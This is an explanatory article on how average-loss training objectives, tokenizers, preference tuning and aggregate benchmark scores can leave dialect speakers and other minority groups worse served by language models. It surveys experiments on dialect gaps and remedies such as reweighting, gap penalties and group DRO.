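# How training objectives and evaluation criteria in language models favour majority groups

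## What it means for an objective or a test to favour a majority

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it to minimise its average error over an enormous collection of writing, and they usually compare finished models by their average scores on standard tests (benchmarks). Each group of people affects an average in proportion to the number of examples that come from it. A model can therefore perform much worse for a group with few examples, such as speakers of a regional dialect or people with uncommon preferences, with little effect on the average. Researchers study this problem as algorithmic bias and fairness, and they disagree about how much of it comes from the data and how much from what developers choose to optimise and measure.

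Most Vietnamese benchmarks, for example, use the standard written language, which is close to northern speech. Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, took 400 standard items from four kinds of task and asked people from six dialect regions to rewrite them without changing the correct answers. Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered 92 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly in standard Vietnamese and 84 percent in the dialect of the central provinces around Hue. Its score for naming the emotion in social media posts fell from 51 to 34. Across all four tasks, it averaged 66.8 in the standard language, 66.3 in the northern dialect and 56.4 in the Hue dialect. The average for all six dialects was 62.4, so the overall loss of 4.4 points understates the loss in the Hue dialect, which was more than ten points.

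The 400 items are spread over four tasks, so a difference of a few points on one task can depend on a handful of questions. The reviewers also judged that only 72.1 percent of the rewrites fully kept the original meaning and that 6.5 percent lost it, so part of the drop may come from altered questions. Such changes probably do not explain most of the drop, because the northern rewrites went through the same process and slightly raised the average score of the ten models in the study.

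The gap was also much smaller in the strongest model that Tran and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, which lost about one point on average over the six dialects. Later results from English suggest that the problem does not disappear as models improve. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English, and found lower accuracy in African American English in every model family, including on GPT-5.5. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports that, on all three of its benchmarks, dialect wording lowered the results of AI agents that search and act on email. Its dialect texts are a deliberate worst case, using every feature at the highest density on record for the variety. Still, the model with the best baseline in that study was also the one whose results shifted significantly under the most kinds of rewording.

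### How developers make and judge a language model

Four stages matter here, and at each of them somebody decides what to optimise or what to count.

A model reads tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. Developers build that list before training by running an algorithm over a sample of text, and the usual algorithms favour strings that occur often. In Yang's example, "building" may be a single token, while "buildin'" is split into three. At this stage, developers decide whose text goes into the sample and what makes one way of splitting it better than another.

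In next-token training, the model gives a probability to every token that might follow a passage, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did follow. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to lower the average loss. Developers choose the mixture of texts and let every token count the same, usually without much discussion. Yang measured the loss of nine open models on the matched reasoning problems and found it higher in African American English for all nine, by about 0.56 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) per token. This means the correct next token typically received a little over half the probability it received in the standard version.

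At this point, a model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as those people would. They then tune the language model to earn high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A penalty keeps the tuned model from differing too much from the reference model, which is the model before tuning. Developers decide who rates the answers, what to do when raters disagree, and how heavy to make the penalty.

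Last, a benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and the way the score is calculated can affect whether a gap between language varieties appears. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used software to rewrite English test questions by the grammar rules of six varieties. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Google's small Gemma 2B model scored 34.1 percent in both standard American English and Singaporean English. But when the researchers looked only at the questions the model had got right in the standard version, its accuracy fell from 100 percent to 78.4 percent in Singaporean English.

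Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. Blind guessing on MMLU yields 25 percent, so a model that scores 34 percent got many of its correct answers by luck, and almost any rewording would turn some of them into errors. This inflates the larger figure. The zero hides many changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. For GPT-4o-mini, which scores 71.5 percent and guesses less, the same two counts give losses of 2.8 and 11.2 points.

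A benchmark can also miss an effect. *DiaLLM* (2026), a study of adapting models to varieties of English, found that further training on text and on example answers accounted for most of the change in benchmark scores. The later alignment stage barely changed the scores, but it visibly changed the text the models wrote. A developer who saw only the scores would have thought that stage harmless or useless to dialect speakers.

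### Groups, losses and balance

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines a social group as a part of the population that shares an identity trait, and adds that people draw and dispute the boundaries of such groups. For training and testing, it is useful to broaden this definition to include people who write a certain way or prefer a certain kind of answer. The majority is then the group with large weight in the data, the ratings or the test, and the minority is the group with small weight, regardless of how many people belong to each. For example, a language with a hundred million speakers who seldom write online is a minority language in the data used to train a tokenizer. A group can also have large weight in the ratings but little in the training text.

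Group loss is the average error on one group's examples. Training normally minimises the average loss, which is the sum of the group losses, each multiplied by that group's share of the examples. The worst-group loss is the highest group loss. One can treat test scores the same way, as with the 62.4 and 56.4 in the Vietnamese case.

A common formal standard, group fairness, looks at the distance between groups. In the version that Gallegos and colleagues give, a model meets it if

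|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

for every pair of groups G and G′, where M is some measure of outcome, such as accuracy, and ε is the difference one is willing to tolerate. The condition has two well-known weaknesses. It can hold for women and men, and for each ethnic group, and still fail for women of one ethnic group. A developer can also satisfy it by making the better-served group worse off, which, as Abeba Birhane notes in the entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is how fairness measures often achieve parity. So the losses themselves need watching, and not only the distance between them.

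Balanced data, unless qualified, are data with the same number of examples from each group. Equal content is a stricter condition that requires each group's examples to express the same things, as in the Vietnamese benchmark, where every dialect has its own version of the same 400 items. Equal quality is a third condition, which requires the text and the labels to be equally accurate for each group. The software that Pan and colleagues used can turn "She is always studying" into "She always studying" in thousands of questions at once. This produces closely matched content, but it is debatable whether a speaker would write the resulting sentences, as the researchers concede.

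The distinction determines which remedies can work. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. A colleague whose model rates female job applicants too low also collects more examples of women, but his model does not improve. Its labels are ratings by human assessors who marked women down, so the new examples have the same fault as the old ones.

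### From biased data to biased design

The idea that a system's design can itself disadvantage people is older than language models. Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites Friedman and Nissenbaum, who in 1996 distinguished between bias that a computer system takes from society, bias that arises from technical constraints, and bias that emerges in use. Machine learning drew attention away from the technical kind for a time. "Bias in, bias out" became a slogan, since it seems natural to blame the data for a model's failures if the model learns everything from data.

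Suresh and Guttag wrote partly in answer to that slogan. They mention a heated public argument over a similar remark by a prominent researcher, and reply that the remark is not necessarily false but treats data as a finished object, when data result from a long series of human choices. Their framework distinguishes seven sources of harm. Historical, representation and measurement bias arise while people produce and collect the data, and deployment bias arises when people use a system for something other than its purpose. The other three directly concern objectives and tests.

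- **Aggregation bias** comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. Their example is a study of tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which general-purpose tools could take the lyrics of a local rapper for aggression.
- **Learning bias** comes from modelling choices that widen differences in performance, with the objective function as the leading instance.
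- **Evaluation bias** comes from benchmarks that do not represent the people who will use the system, and averages can make it worse. Images of dark-skinned women made up 7.4 percent of one common face benchmark and 4.4 percent of another, so a system could fail on every one of those images and still score above 92 percent on either.

Suresh and Guttag added learning bias to their framework after it first circulated in 2019, and they credit the category to Sara Hooker's April 2021 paper, *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”*. Hooker argues that a model can contribute to harm rather than merely reflect its dataset. Hooker adds that repairing a dataset by resampling or reweighting requires knowing in advance which traits will matter and having complete labels for those traits and their proxies, which is expensive and often impossible. Changing the model's design may be cheaper.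 The paper also cites evidence that the length of training and the use of privacy techniques affect accuracy for groups with little data.

Gallegos and colleagues applied this point to language models. Their survey lists four places where a majority might be favoured: optimising accuracy rather than some measure of fairness, weighting all training instances equally when some errors could count for more, ranking possible outputs when a model writes, and using aggregate scores that obscure differences between groups. They took the list from earlier work on machine learning in general and did not measure how large any of these effects is in a language model.

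Some critics think this discussion is too narrow. Birhane reports the objection that the term "algorithmic bias" makes harm look like a technical accident and draws attention away from who holds power over these systems. The objection is serious, and changing the loss function would not address it. But whether a given loss function makes matters worse is a separate question, which experiments can answer.

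### A weak and a strong form of the claim

The weak claim is that uneven data create a gap between groups and the objective adds to it. The strong claim is that the objective causes a gap even when the data are balanced. People easily shift from one claim to the other, although the two need different evidence.

To test the weak form, an experimenter can leave the data uneven, change only the objective or some other design choice, and see whether the minority's loss changes relative to the majority's. The strong form is much harder to test, because the experimenter has to assemble training data with equal numbers from each group, preferably with equal content and quality as well, train a model on them from the start, and still find a gap. Even then, the objective may not be the cause, because one group's examples may simply be harder for that model to learn, which is called a difficulty disparity.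 The experimenter would also have to show that another objective leaves a smaller gap on the same balanced data.

A training objective shapes a model, while a benchmark can affect which finished model a developer picks. In the Vietnamese results, for example, Qwen2.5 3B and Google's Gemma 3 4B are practically tied on standard Vietnamese, at 66.8 and 66.6, but Gemma leads by 62.1 to 56.4 in the Hue dialect. A developer who goes by the standard score has a very slight reason to choose Qwen, even though Gemma handles the Hue dialect better.

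The dialect studies are much less informative about training objectives. They use matched test items, but they test finished models, whose training text very probably contained little of the dialects in question. Yang concludes that the disadvantage accumulates at every step of the pipeline, but the measurements do not support so strong a claim, because the reward models in that study favoured standard English on some tasks and African American English on others. Yang also trained no models, and acknowledges that the experiments cannot identify the point in training at which the disparity arises. The measurements fit equally well with an explanation based on data alone, in which enough African American English in the training text would close the gap under the ordinary objective.

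## Why minimising average loss can leave a group behind, even with equal data

Whether more data would close such a gap depends partly on how an average works. Suppose that k groups supply the training examples, in shares p₁ to pₖ, and that L₁(θ) to Lₖ(θ) are their group losses when the model has parameters θ. The average loss is then

L(θ) = p₁L₁(θ) + p₂L₂(θ) + … + pₖLₖ(θ).

If one group supplies 90 percent of the examples and another 10 percent, cutting the larger group's loss by 0.1 lowers the average as much as cutting the smaller group's loss by 0.9.

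Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a small example. Everyone in the majority wants the answer −1, everyone in the minority wants +1, and the model can give only one number. If the minority is 10 percent and the loss is the squared distance from the wanted answer, the number that minimises average loss is the mean, 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8. The majority's loss is then 0.04 and the minority's is 3.24, 81 times as high. The answer 0 would give both groups a loss of 1, but it would raise the average from 0.36 to 1, so training moves away from it.

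With absolute distance as the loss, the best number is the median, −1. The majority then has no loss and the minority has a loss of 2. The minority's examples don't affect the answer, and wouldn't even if they made up 49 percent of the data.

When the two groups are equal in size, the answer that minimises squared loss is 0, which is equally far from both. With absolute loss, every number from −1 to +1 has the same average loss of 1. That includes −1, which is exactly right for one group and off by 2 for the other. A single extra example from either group moves the best answer all the way to that group's value.

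A group can also have equal weight in the training data overall but be underrepresented within particular categories. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, trained a classifier to identify which of 28 professions a person had from their biography. It recognised some professions more often for men and others more often for women, with a typical gap of 16.0 percentage points. Giving women and men the same total weight in training only reduced the gap to 15.6 points, because women could still be a small minority within a particular profession. Balancing the two within each profession reduced it to 9.7 points, and overall accuracy fell from 82.3 to 79.4 percent.

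### Equal numbers and unequal difficulty

A second toy example shows how a gap can arise when the groups are the same size. A model has one unit of capacity to divide between two groups. A group that receives capacity c has a loss of 1/c if it is the easy group and 4/c if it is the hard one. With c for the easy group and 1 − c for the hard group, the average loss is

½ [1/c + 4/(1 − c)].

At the minimum, moving a little capacity from one group to the other must leave the sum unchanged, so 1/c² = 4/(1 − c)², which gives c = 1/3. The hard group receives two thirds of the capacity but still has twice the loss, 6 against 3, even though both groups have the same amount of data.

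Giving the easy group one fifth of the capacity would serve both groups equally, with a loss of 5 each. Training that minimised the worst-group loss would choose this division, but training on the average loss does not, because the average would rise from 4.5 to 5. The example therefore satisfies the strong form of the claim, though only because of the chosen numbers, 1 and 4. It also shows that minimising average loss does not always work against the harder group, since splitting the capacity in half would leave that group worse off, with a loss of 8 against 2 for the easy group.

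Language models seem to divide limited capacity in this way. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Their theory treats a well-trained model as the solution to a knapsack problem, in which each unit of capacity goes wherever it lowers the overall loss most. Under this theory, the biographies receive no capacity if they make up less than some threshold share of the data.

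The experiments largely supported this. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25 percent of the text or less, and began to learn them steadily only above 30 percent. At 20 percent, accuracy stayed near zero even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Removing some biographies worked better than training for longer, because each remaining one then appeared more often. With a larger model, removing half of them raised accuracy from near zero to 37 percent.

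However, invented biographies are a poor stand-in for a dialect. The theory assumes that the two kinds of text share no information, but a dialect shares most of its grammar and vocabulary with the standard language, so the threshold would probably be less abrupt for a dialect, or absent. The data were also uneven by design, so the result supports the capacity mechanism but does not show that a gap appears when the data are balanced.

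### Experiments with balanced data

In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) looked directly for such a gap. They studied image classifiers, and the work predates most current language models, so it can only suggest what to look for in language.

They measured how well ResNet-18, a common image network, could tell apart each pair of broad categories in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. Flowers were easy to separate from aquatic mammals, while medium-sized mammals were hard to separate from carnivores. They then combined an easy pair and a hard pair into one task with two possible answers. Each pair was treated as a group, and both groups had the same number of images and the same mix of answers.

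For each task, they trained the network on each group alone and recorded the difference in test accuracy. Then they trained it on both groups together and measured the difference again. The amplification factor is the second difference divided by the first, so a value above 1 means that joint training widened the gap. Across 30 such tasks, the factor was 1.19 (±0.12) for ResNet-18 and 0.84 (±0.04) for LeNet, a much simpler network. This is only weak evidence in LeNet's favour, because the simpler models did poorly on the whole dataset, which left less room for a gap.

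Showing that one group is harder to model than another is different from showing that joint training widens the gap between them. In the capacity example, the groups would have losses of 1 and 4 if each had the whole model to itself. When they share the model, their losses are 3 and 6. The difference is 3 in both cases, so joint training has not widened the gap.

Which group is hard depends on the model as well as the data. Bell and Sagun found that the ranking of category pairs differed between networks, and that a simple measure of how far apart two categories lie in the data predicted almost nothing about ResNet-18's accuracy on them. Amplification also varied with training length and network width. The amplification factor peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1, so a developer who stops early may get a larger gap. In wider versions of the network, the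 factor was close to 1.

They also used photographs of faces from the FairFace dataset, with equal numbers for each race label and the same spread of ages. ResNet-18 was worst at guessing the age of people whom annotators had labelled black, and in all but one comparison the gap was larger than expected from separate training. For faces labelled white, joint training made the gaps smaller. Drawing the black-labelled faces twice as often during training narrowed their gap on the same balanced images. That amounts to changing the weights in the objective, so for image classifiers the result comes close to what the strong form requires. One doubt is that the ages are annotators' guesses, which may be less accurate for some groups.

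Joint training can also help. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derived each group's expected error for a simplified linear model. The theory reproduces amplification with two equal groups, mostly when the model has more parameters than examples. They then trained image networks on handwritten digits in two colours, with wrong labels on about 5 percent of the red digits and 25 percent of the green ones. Separate models for each colour differed widely in accuracy, but a joint model trained on both colours was almost equally accurate on both, because what it learned from the cleaner red digits also applied to the green ones. Dialects of one language may resemble this case, since much of what a model learns from one is useful for another.

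The closest tests in language give mixed results. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, trained a small text classifier to flag harmful requests to image generators. Trained on standard English only, it was 68 percent accurate for the worst-served group. When six varieties of English each made up a sixth of the same amount of training data, this rose to 99.95 percent, so balanced data closed the gap even with the ordinary average loss. But the task was probably too easy to be a strict test. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which may have made them easy to tell apart, and a nearly perfect score leaves almost no room for a difference. A language model also wrote the dialect versions, which may be more regular than what people write.

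Han and colleagues got a different result on a harder task, in which they trained a classifier to predict from a tweet's text whether its emoji was positive or negative. The dataset had equal numbers of tweets in African American and standard American English, and equal numbers of each sentiment, yet the gap was 31.0 points. Balancing the two varieties within each sentiment reduced it to 21.5 points. Unequal difficulty could explain the remaining gap. So could the classifier's inputs, which came from an older network trained on its own data, or the labels, if speakers of the two varieties use emoji differently.

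In speech recognition, *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that identify speech sounds from a larger model's internal representations. Probes trained on a balanced set of speakers still did best on native speakers, adults and white speakers. In the models' later layers, probes did best on these groups regardless of which group's speech they were trained on. A lack of training data for the probes cannot explain this, but the speech models themselves were not trained on balanced data.

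Yang got closer to how language models are trained by computing gradients. A text's gradient is the adjustment to the parameters that would most quickly reduce the loss on that text. Across nine models, the gradients for the same problem in standard and African American English differed more than those for two unrelated texts in standard English. Yang infers that the dialect is harder for the models to learn from. The result suggests that learning from one version carries over poorly to the other, but it does not show that the dialect is inherently hard to learn, because these models, too, had already been trained.

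None of these experiments trained a language model from scratch on equal amounts of each variety, so the strong form of the claim, though plausible, is untested for language models.

### Telling the causes apart

We cannot tell what caused a gap in the results from the gap alone. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, list ways a classifier can fail a group without anyone intending it. They call the effect in the −1 and +1 example the "tyranny of the majority", and note that it is worse when the model is inflexible or has no information that distinguishes the groups. A shortage of examples is a separate problem, because a small sample is a less reliable guide whatever the objective.

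Some other causes do not depend on how many examples a group has. For example, people's weight is harder to judge when they wear loose clothes, and a speech recogniser may need different acoustic information for tonal languages, in which pitch distinguishes words. A more technical cause is regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters small to prevent overfitting. Gupta and colleagues imagine a model that predicts film ratings from the cast, with one parameter for each actor. Shrinking the parameter of an actor who made few films barely raises the average loss, so the penalty mostly affects rare cases.

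The table lists these causes alongside the two usual proposed fixes, equal data for each group and a larger model. It also includes another cause, noisy labels, as in the green-digit example.

| Cause of the gap | Do equal numbers remove it? | Does a larger model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The average favours the larger group | Usually | Yes, if it can tell the groups apart |
| One group has too few examples | Yes | No |
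| The model is too inflexible to suit both groups | No | Yes |
| One group's examples are harder | No | Sometimes |
| The input lacks information that one group needs | No | No |
| One group's labels are less accurate | No | No |
| Regularisation shrinks parameters for rare cases | Mostly | Not by itself |

The causes also interact. In the tweet experiment, Han and colleagues gave the classifier an extra input indicating the tweet's variety. On its own, this input widened the gap from 31.0 to 65.2 points, since the classifier could use the uneven mix of sentiments within each variety. With balanced weights, the same input narrowed the gap from 21.5 to 13.8 points. Part of the gap therefore came from making one model treat both varieties alike, and more data of the same kind would not necessarily have removed it.

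### When badly served users leave

The groups so far have had fixed sizes, but in a service that retrains on its own users' data, the sizes can change in response to the model. Hashimoto and colleagues use the term "disparity amplification" for a cycle in which people who get poor results leave, the next model learns from fewer people in their group, and the group's results get worse. Bell and Sagun measured a different kind of amplification, which takes place within a single training run.

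In the mathematical version, a fraction of each group's users stays after every round, and that fraction is smaller when the group's loss is higher. New users then join and the developer retrains the model. A fixed point is a mix of users that stays the same from one round to the next. It is stable if small disturbances die out.

Suppose two groups start at a fixed point with equal sizes and equal losses. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this fair position is unstable if the groups' losses are sensitive enough to a small change in the mix of the two groups. The sensitivity required is lower when a small rise in loss drives many users away, and higher when many leave every round anyway, because the equal numbers of newcomers then keep restoring the balance.

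In the example with −1 and +1, let the loss be the squared distance and let the fraction of users who stay be e^(−loss), which is 37 percent at a loss of 1. The sensitivity is then 4, which is above the threshold of 2(e − 1), or about 3.4. If one group is 1 percent above its balanced size and the other 1 percent below, the model's answer shifts slightly and the losses become about 0.98 and 1.02. After departures and arrivals, the groups are about 1.1 percent away from balance. The imbalance grows by roughly a tenth each round, and the process ends with the model giving one group exactly the answer it wants. With absolute loss, no rule for how users respond can make the fair position stable.

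A simulation with a less artificial model produced the same outcome. It began with two groups of 1,000 users each and a classifier that separated two kinds of case with a straight line. One line classified both groups well, but the best line for either group alone was no better than guessing for the other. Each round, users left each group in proportion to its error rate, and 1,000 new users joined it. Chance gave one group slightly more data, and retraining then favoured that group. In most runs, the other group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 hardly any of the data came from that group.

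The groups began with equal data and equal accuracy, so the initial data cannot have caused the disparity. But the researchers chose the rule that determined when users left, and real users may have no alternative service or may leave for other reasons. The loop also requires training data from current users, so it fits ratings and logged conversations much better than a fixed collection of web pages. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a robust form of training to stop the loop and tested it with an autocomplete system.

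### Whether a larger model solves the problem

The main objection is that the toy models are too small. If the model could give −1 to one group and +1 to the other, neither group would be worse off. More generally, if a single set of parameters minimises every group's loss at once, it also minimises any weighted sum of those losses, so the groups' shares no longer matter.

Language models seem to have the information they would need to handle language varieties separately, because a text usually reveals which variety it is in. Yang found that a simple classifier could identify a problem's dialect from a model's internal state with at least 99 percent accuracy in all nine models tested.

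Two difficulties remain. First, language models do not have the capacity to learn everything in their training text. By the trend Gu and colleagues measured, a model ten times larger can learn facts about fourteen times rarer, but even rarer facts stay unlearned. Second, fitting the training examples does not guarantee equal results on new ones. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, ResNet-18 reached perfect accuracy on the training images of both groups, but Bell and Sagun still measured a lasting gap on test images. Subramonian and colleagues' theory also includes cases where the groups' errors differ no matter how many parameters the model has.

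Whether more capacity closes the gap depends on whether one measures it as a difference or a ratio. If the model in the capacity example has C units instead of one, the hard group's loss is 6/C and the other group's is 3/C. Both losses and the difference between them approach zero as C grows, but the hard group's loss is always twice the other's.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied this ratio in practice. The loss of a language model tends to fall as a power of the computing effort F spent on training it, roughly aF^(−b). For two groups with constants a₁, b₁ and a₂, b₂, the ratio of the second group's loss to the first's is

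(a₂/a₁) F^(b₁ − b₂),

which shrinks if the second group improves faster and grows if it improves more slowly. They trained 255 models on three standard text collections, over a hundredfold range of computing effort. Like all the studies of scale that follow, this one used uneven text, so it bears on the weak form of the claim.

The results for academic subjects supported the objection, because the gap narrowed as models grew. On one web collection, the humanities trailed science and technology by 21 percent in the smallest models and by 4 percent in the largest. On another, the gap shrank from 21 to 12 percent.

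The loss fell for all national varieties of written English, but the gap to American English narrowed only for some. With each tenfold increase in computation, the gap shrank by 0.3 to 0.5 percent for Canada, stayed about the same for Singapore, and grew by 0.3 to 0.8 percent for Nigeria and by 0.5 to 0.9 percent for Sri Lanka. Across ten varieties, those with more English speakers online when the test texts were collected improved faster, with a correlation above 0.8.

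Held and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of text separately. Training a model of fixed size on more text left the gaps almost unchanged, while enlarging the model on a fixed amount of text changed them in much the same way as in the main experiment. This counts against the objection, because the extra capacity seems to have gone disproportionately to varieties that were already well represented. However, the changes are small, and the largest of these models used far less computation than a commercial one, so we can only guess whether the trend continues at that scale.

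Studies of larger models do not show the gap closing reliably either. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher model, compared how well models of different sizes predicted tweets typical of African American users and of white users. Predictions improved with size at about the same rate for both groups, so the gap remained. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024) found that, in two model families, larger models fit the English of different countries about as unevenly as smaller ones. In Yang's more recent reasoning tests, the disadvantage of African American English appeared at every model size.

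Some evidence points the other way. GPT-4o lost little on average on Vietnamese dialects. Pan and colleagues found that Gemma 2B lost 21.5 points in Singaporean English, while the larger Mistral 7B lost only 10.0 by the same count. Part of that difference is probably due to lucky guesses by Gemma, and GPT-4o-mini did no better than Mistral.

More computation when answering can also help. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's gap between standard and African American English fell from about 11.6 to 4.3 points when the model reasoned step by step. But Llama 3.1 70B, one of the largest models in the study, still did significantly worse in African American English.

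Recognising a language variety is simpler than reasoning in it, and *DialectLLM* (2026) found that recognition improved with model size before levelling off. Even so, Claude Opus 4.1 identified Canadian English correctly in only 33 percent of cases and mistook it for American English in 31 percent. *Ticket-Bench* (2025), which tests AI agents in several languages, found that the spread in accuracy between languages shrank with model size in some model families and grew in others.

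## Training objectives that give weight to the worst-served group

Since larger models do not reliably close these gaps, some researchers have tried changing what training minimises. Most keep the loss for each group but change how much weight it gets. A developer can fix the weights in advance, add a penalty for the gap between groups, or adjust the weights during training to favour whichever group is doing worst. If group membership is unknown, training can instead give more weight to the individual examples with the highest losses.

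The capacity example shows how these choices differ. In that example, minimising the average loss leaves the easy group with a loss of 3 and the hard group with a loss of 6.

### Weights, penalties and the worst group

Reweighting multiplies each group's loss by a fixed number, usually the inverse of the group's share of the data, so that small groups count as much as large ones. Weighting by inverse share changes nothing in the capacity example, because the groups are already the same size. The two losses become equal only if the hard group counts four times as much as the easy one, and a developer cannot work out that ratio from the group sizes.

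A gap penalty adds a term to the average loss L(θ):

L(θ) + λ (L₁(θ) − L₂(θ))²,

where λ sets how much the gap matters. With λ at 0.07, the losses in the example settle at about 4 and 5.3, and a larger λ brings them closer to 5 each. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, showed that a penalty of this kind is itself a form of reweighting. Their version uses the absolute difference instead of the square and compares groups within each label. With two groups, it adds λ to the weight of the group that currently has the higher loss and subtracts λ from the weight of the other. It follows that if λ is larger than the better-served group's share of the examples, that group's weight becomes negative, and training then pushes its loss up.

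Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, drops the average altogether and looks for the parameters that minimise the worst-group loss:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worked out a stable way to do this with neural networks. Switching all attention to whichever group is worst at each moment can make training erratic. Their algorithm therefore gives each group a weight q_g, starts with equal weights, and alternates between two steps:

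1. Multiply each weight q_g by e^(ηL_g), then divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.
2. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the weighted sum of the group losses.

The constant η controls how quickly the weights change. With η = 0.1, losses of 3 and 6 change equal weights to 0.43 and 0.57. If the model then trains fully with those weights, the losses become 3.3 and 5.7, and the next update moves the weights a little further. The weights stop changing at 0.2 and 0.8. At that point the easy group has one fifth of the capacity and both groups have a loss of 5, so the update multiplies both weights by the same factor.

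| What training minimises | Easy group's loss | Hard group's loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Average loss with groups reweighted by size | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Average loss plus 0.07 × squared gap | 4 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Worst-group loss | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Lowering the hard group's loss by 1 raises the easy group's by 2, so the average goes up. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile is a moral question, and Hashimoto and colleagues answer it with John Rawls's difference principle, which ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off group does. They accept that their approach inherits the objections to Rawls, including that the principle is too averse to risk. Someone who cares about the total but minds large losses more than small ones might prefer a point in between, such as losses of 4 and 5.3.

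### Gap penalties on real text

Shen and colleagues tested their penalty on a tweet-sentiment task like the one Han and colleagues used. The training data was again balanced by variety and by sentiment, but 80 percent of the tweets in African American English were happy, against 20 percent of those in standard American English. With the ordinary loss, the gap between the two varieties was 40.2 points. Reweighting every combination of variety and sentiment cut it to 14.7, and the penalty cut it to 10.8, so the uneven combinations caused most of the gap. Overall performance also rose, from 72.1 to 76.2 with reweighting and to 75.0 with the penalty. The test tweets had an even mix of combinations, so a model that had learned to predict sentiment from dialect did badly on them.

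In *Fairly Accurate*, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2024) applied a squared penalty to every pair among seven groups. The task was to recognise which ethnic or racial group a social media post is about, which matters for systems that moderate abuse. With the ordinary loss, accuracy ranged from 65.0 percent for posts about Native Americans to 86.9 percent for posts about Black people, which were by far the most numerous. The penalty narrowed the largest gap from 21.9 to 5.5 points. Accuracy rose for five groups and fell by 3.1 and 1.5 points for the two best-served groups, and the average across groups rose from 77.3 to 82.0 percent.

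The number of examples from each group does not fully explain the original gap. Posts about Middle Eastern people and posts about white people were almost equally common, yet the model was 9.9 points less accurate on posts about white people. The ordinary loss in this study also added up the groups' average errors regardless of group size, so the groups already had equal weight.

*Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2025) compares a new penalty with the one from Shen and colleagues, using a toxic speech classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018. Without either penalty, the classifier was 90.4 percent accurate on tweets in standard American English and 84.5 percent on tweets in African American English. Both penalties lowered overall accuracy somewhat, to the same level, but the new one narrowed the gap between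 the two groups of tweets by 0.9 points more.

The labels make this result hard to interpret. Human annotators had marked 96 percent of the African American English tweets as toxic, compared with 75 percent of the other tweets. The researchers warn of annotation bias but did not try to correct it. If the annotators were prejudiced, equal accuracy means only that the model reproduces their prejudice equally well for both groups.

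### When nobody knows the groups

All of these methods need a group label for every training example, and most text comes without one. Hashimoto and colleagues' method against the cycle of departing users does not need labels. The developer specifies only α, the share of the smallest group to be protected. Training then minimises the highest loss over all reweightings of the examples that stay within a set distance of the original data. The researchers set that distance at (1/α − 1)², measured by chi-squared divergence, so that this highest loss is never lower than the loss of any group with a share of at least α. Minimising it therefore limits the loss of every such group.

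In practice this comes down to a simple rule. Choose a threshold τ, ignore every example whose loss is below it, and square the excess of the rest:

minimise the average of max(0, loss − τ)².

An example whose loss exceeds the threshold by twice as much has twice the influence on the parameters. In the −1 and +1 example, with absolute distance as the loss and a minority of 10 percent, a threshold of 0.95 moves the answer from −1 to −0.04. The minority's loss falls from 2 to 1.04 and the majority's rises from 0 to 0.96, even though training used no group labels.

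Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on an autocomplete system, which suggests the next word as a person types. They made five mixtures from 366,361 tweets classified by dialect as African American or standard American English, with African American English supplying between 10 and 90 percent of each mixture. They trained two models on each mixture, one on the average loss and one with the robust rule. Each of 1,000 workers hired online then used one of the ten resulting systems to retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rated the experience from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system.

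The researchers used these answers to simulate dissatisfied users leaving and the system being retrained on the rest. Robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention rate from 0.7 to 0.85, while the majority's figures fell slightly. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the loss function did not quite measure what they cared about.

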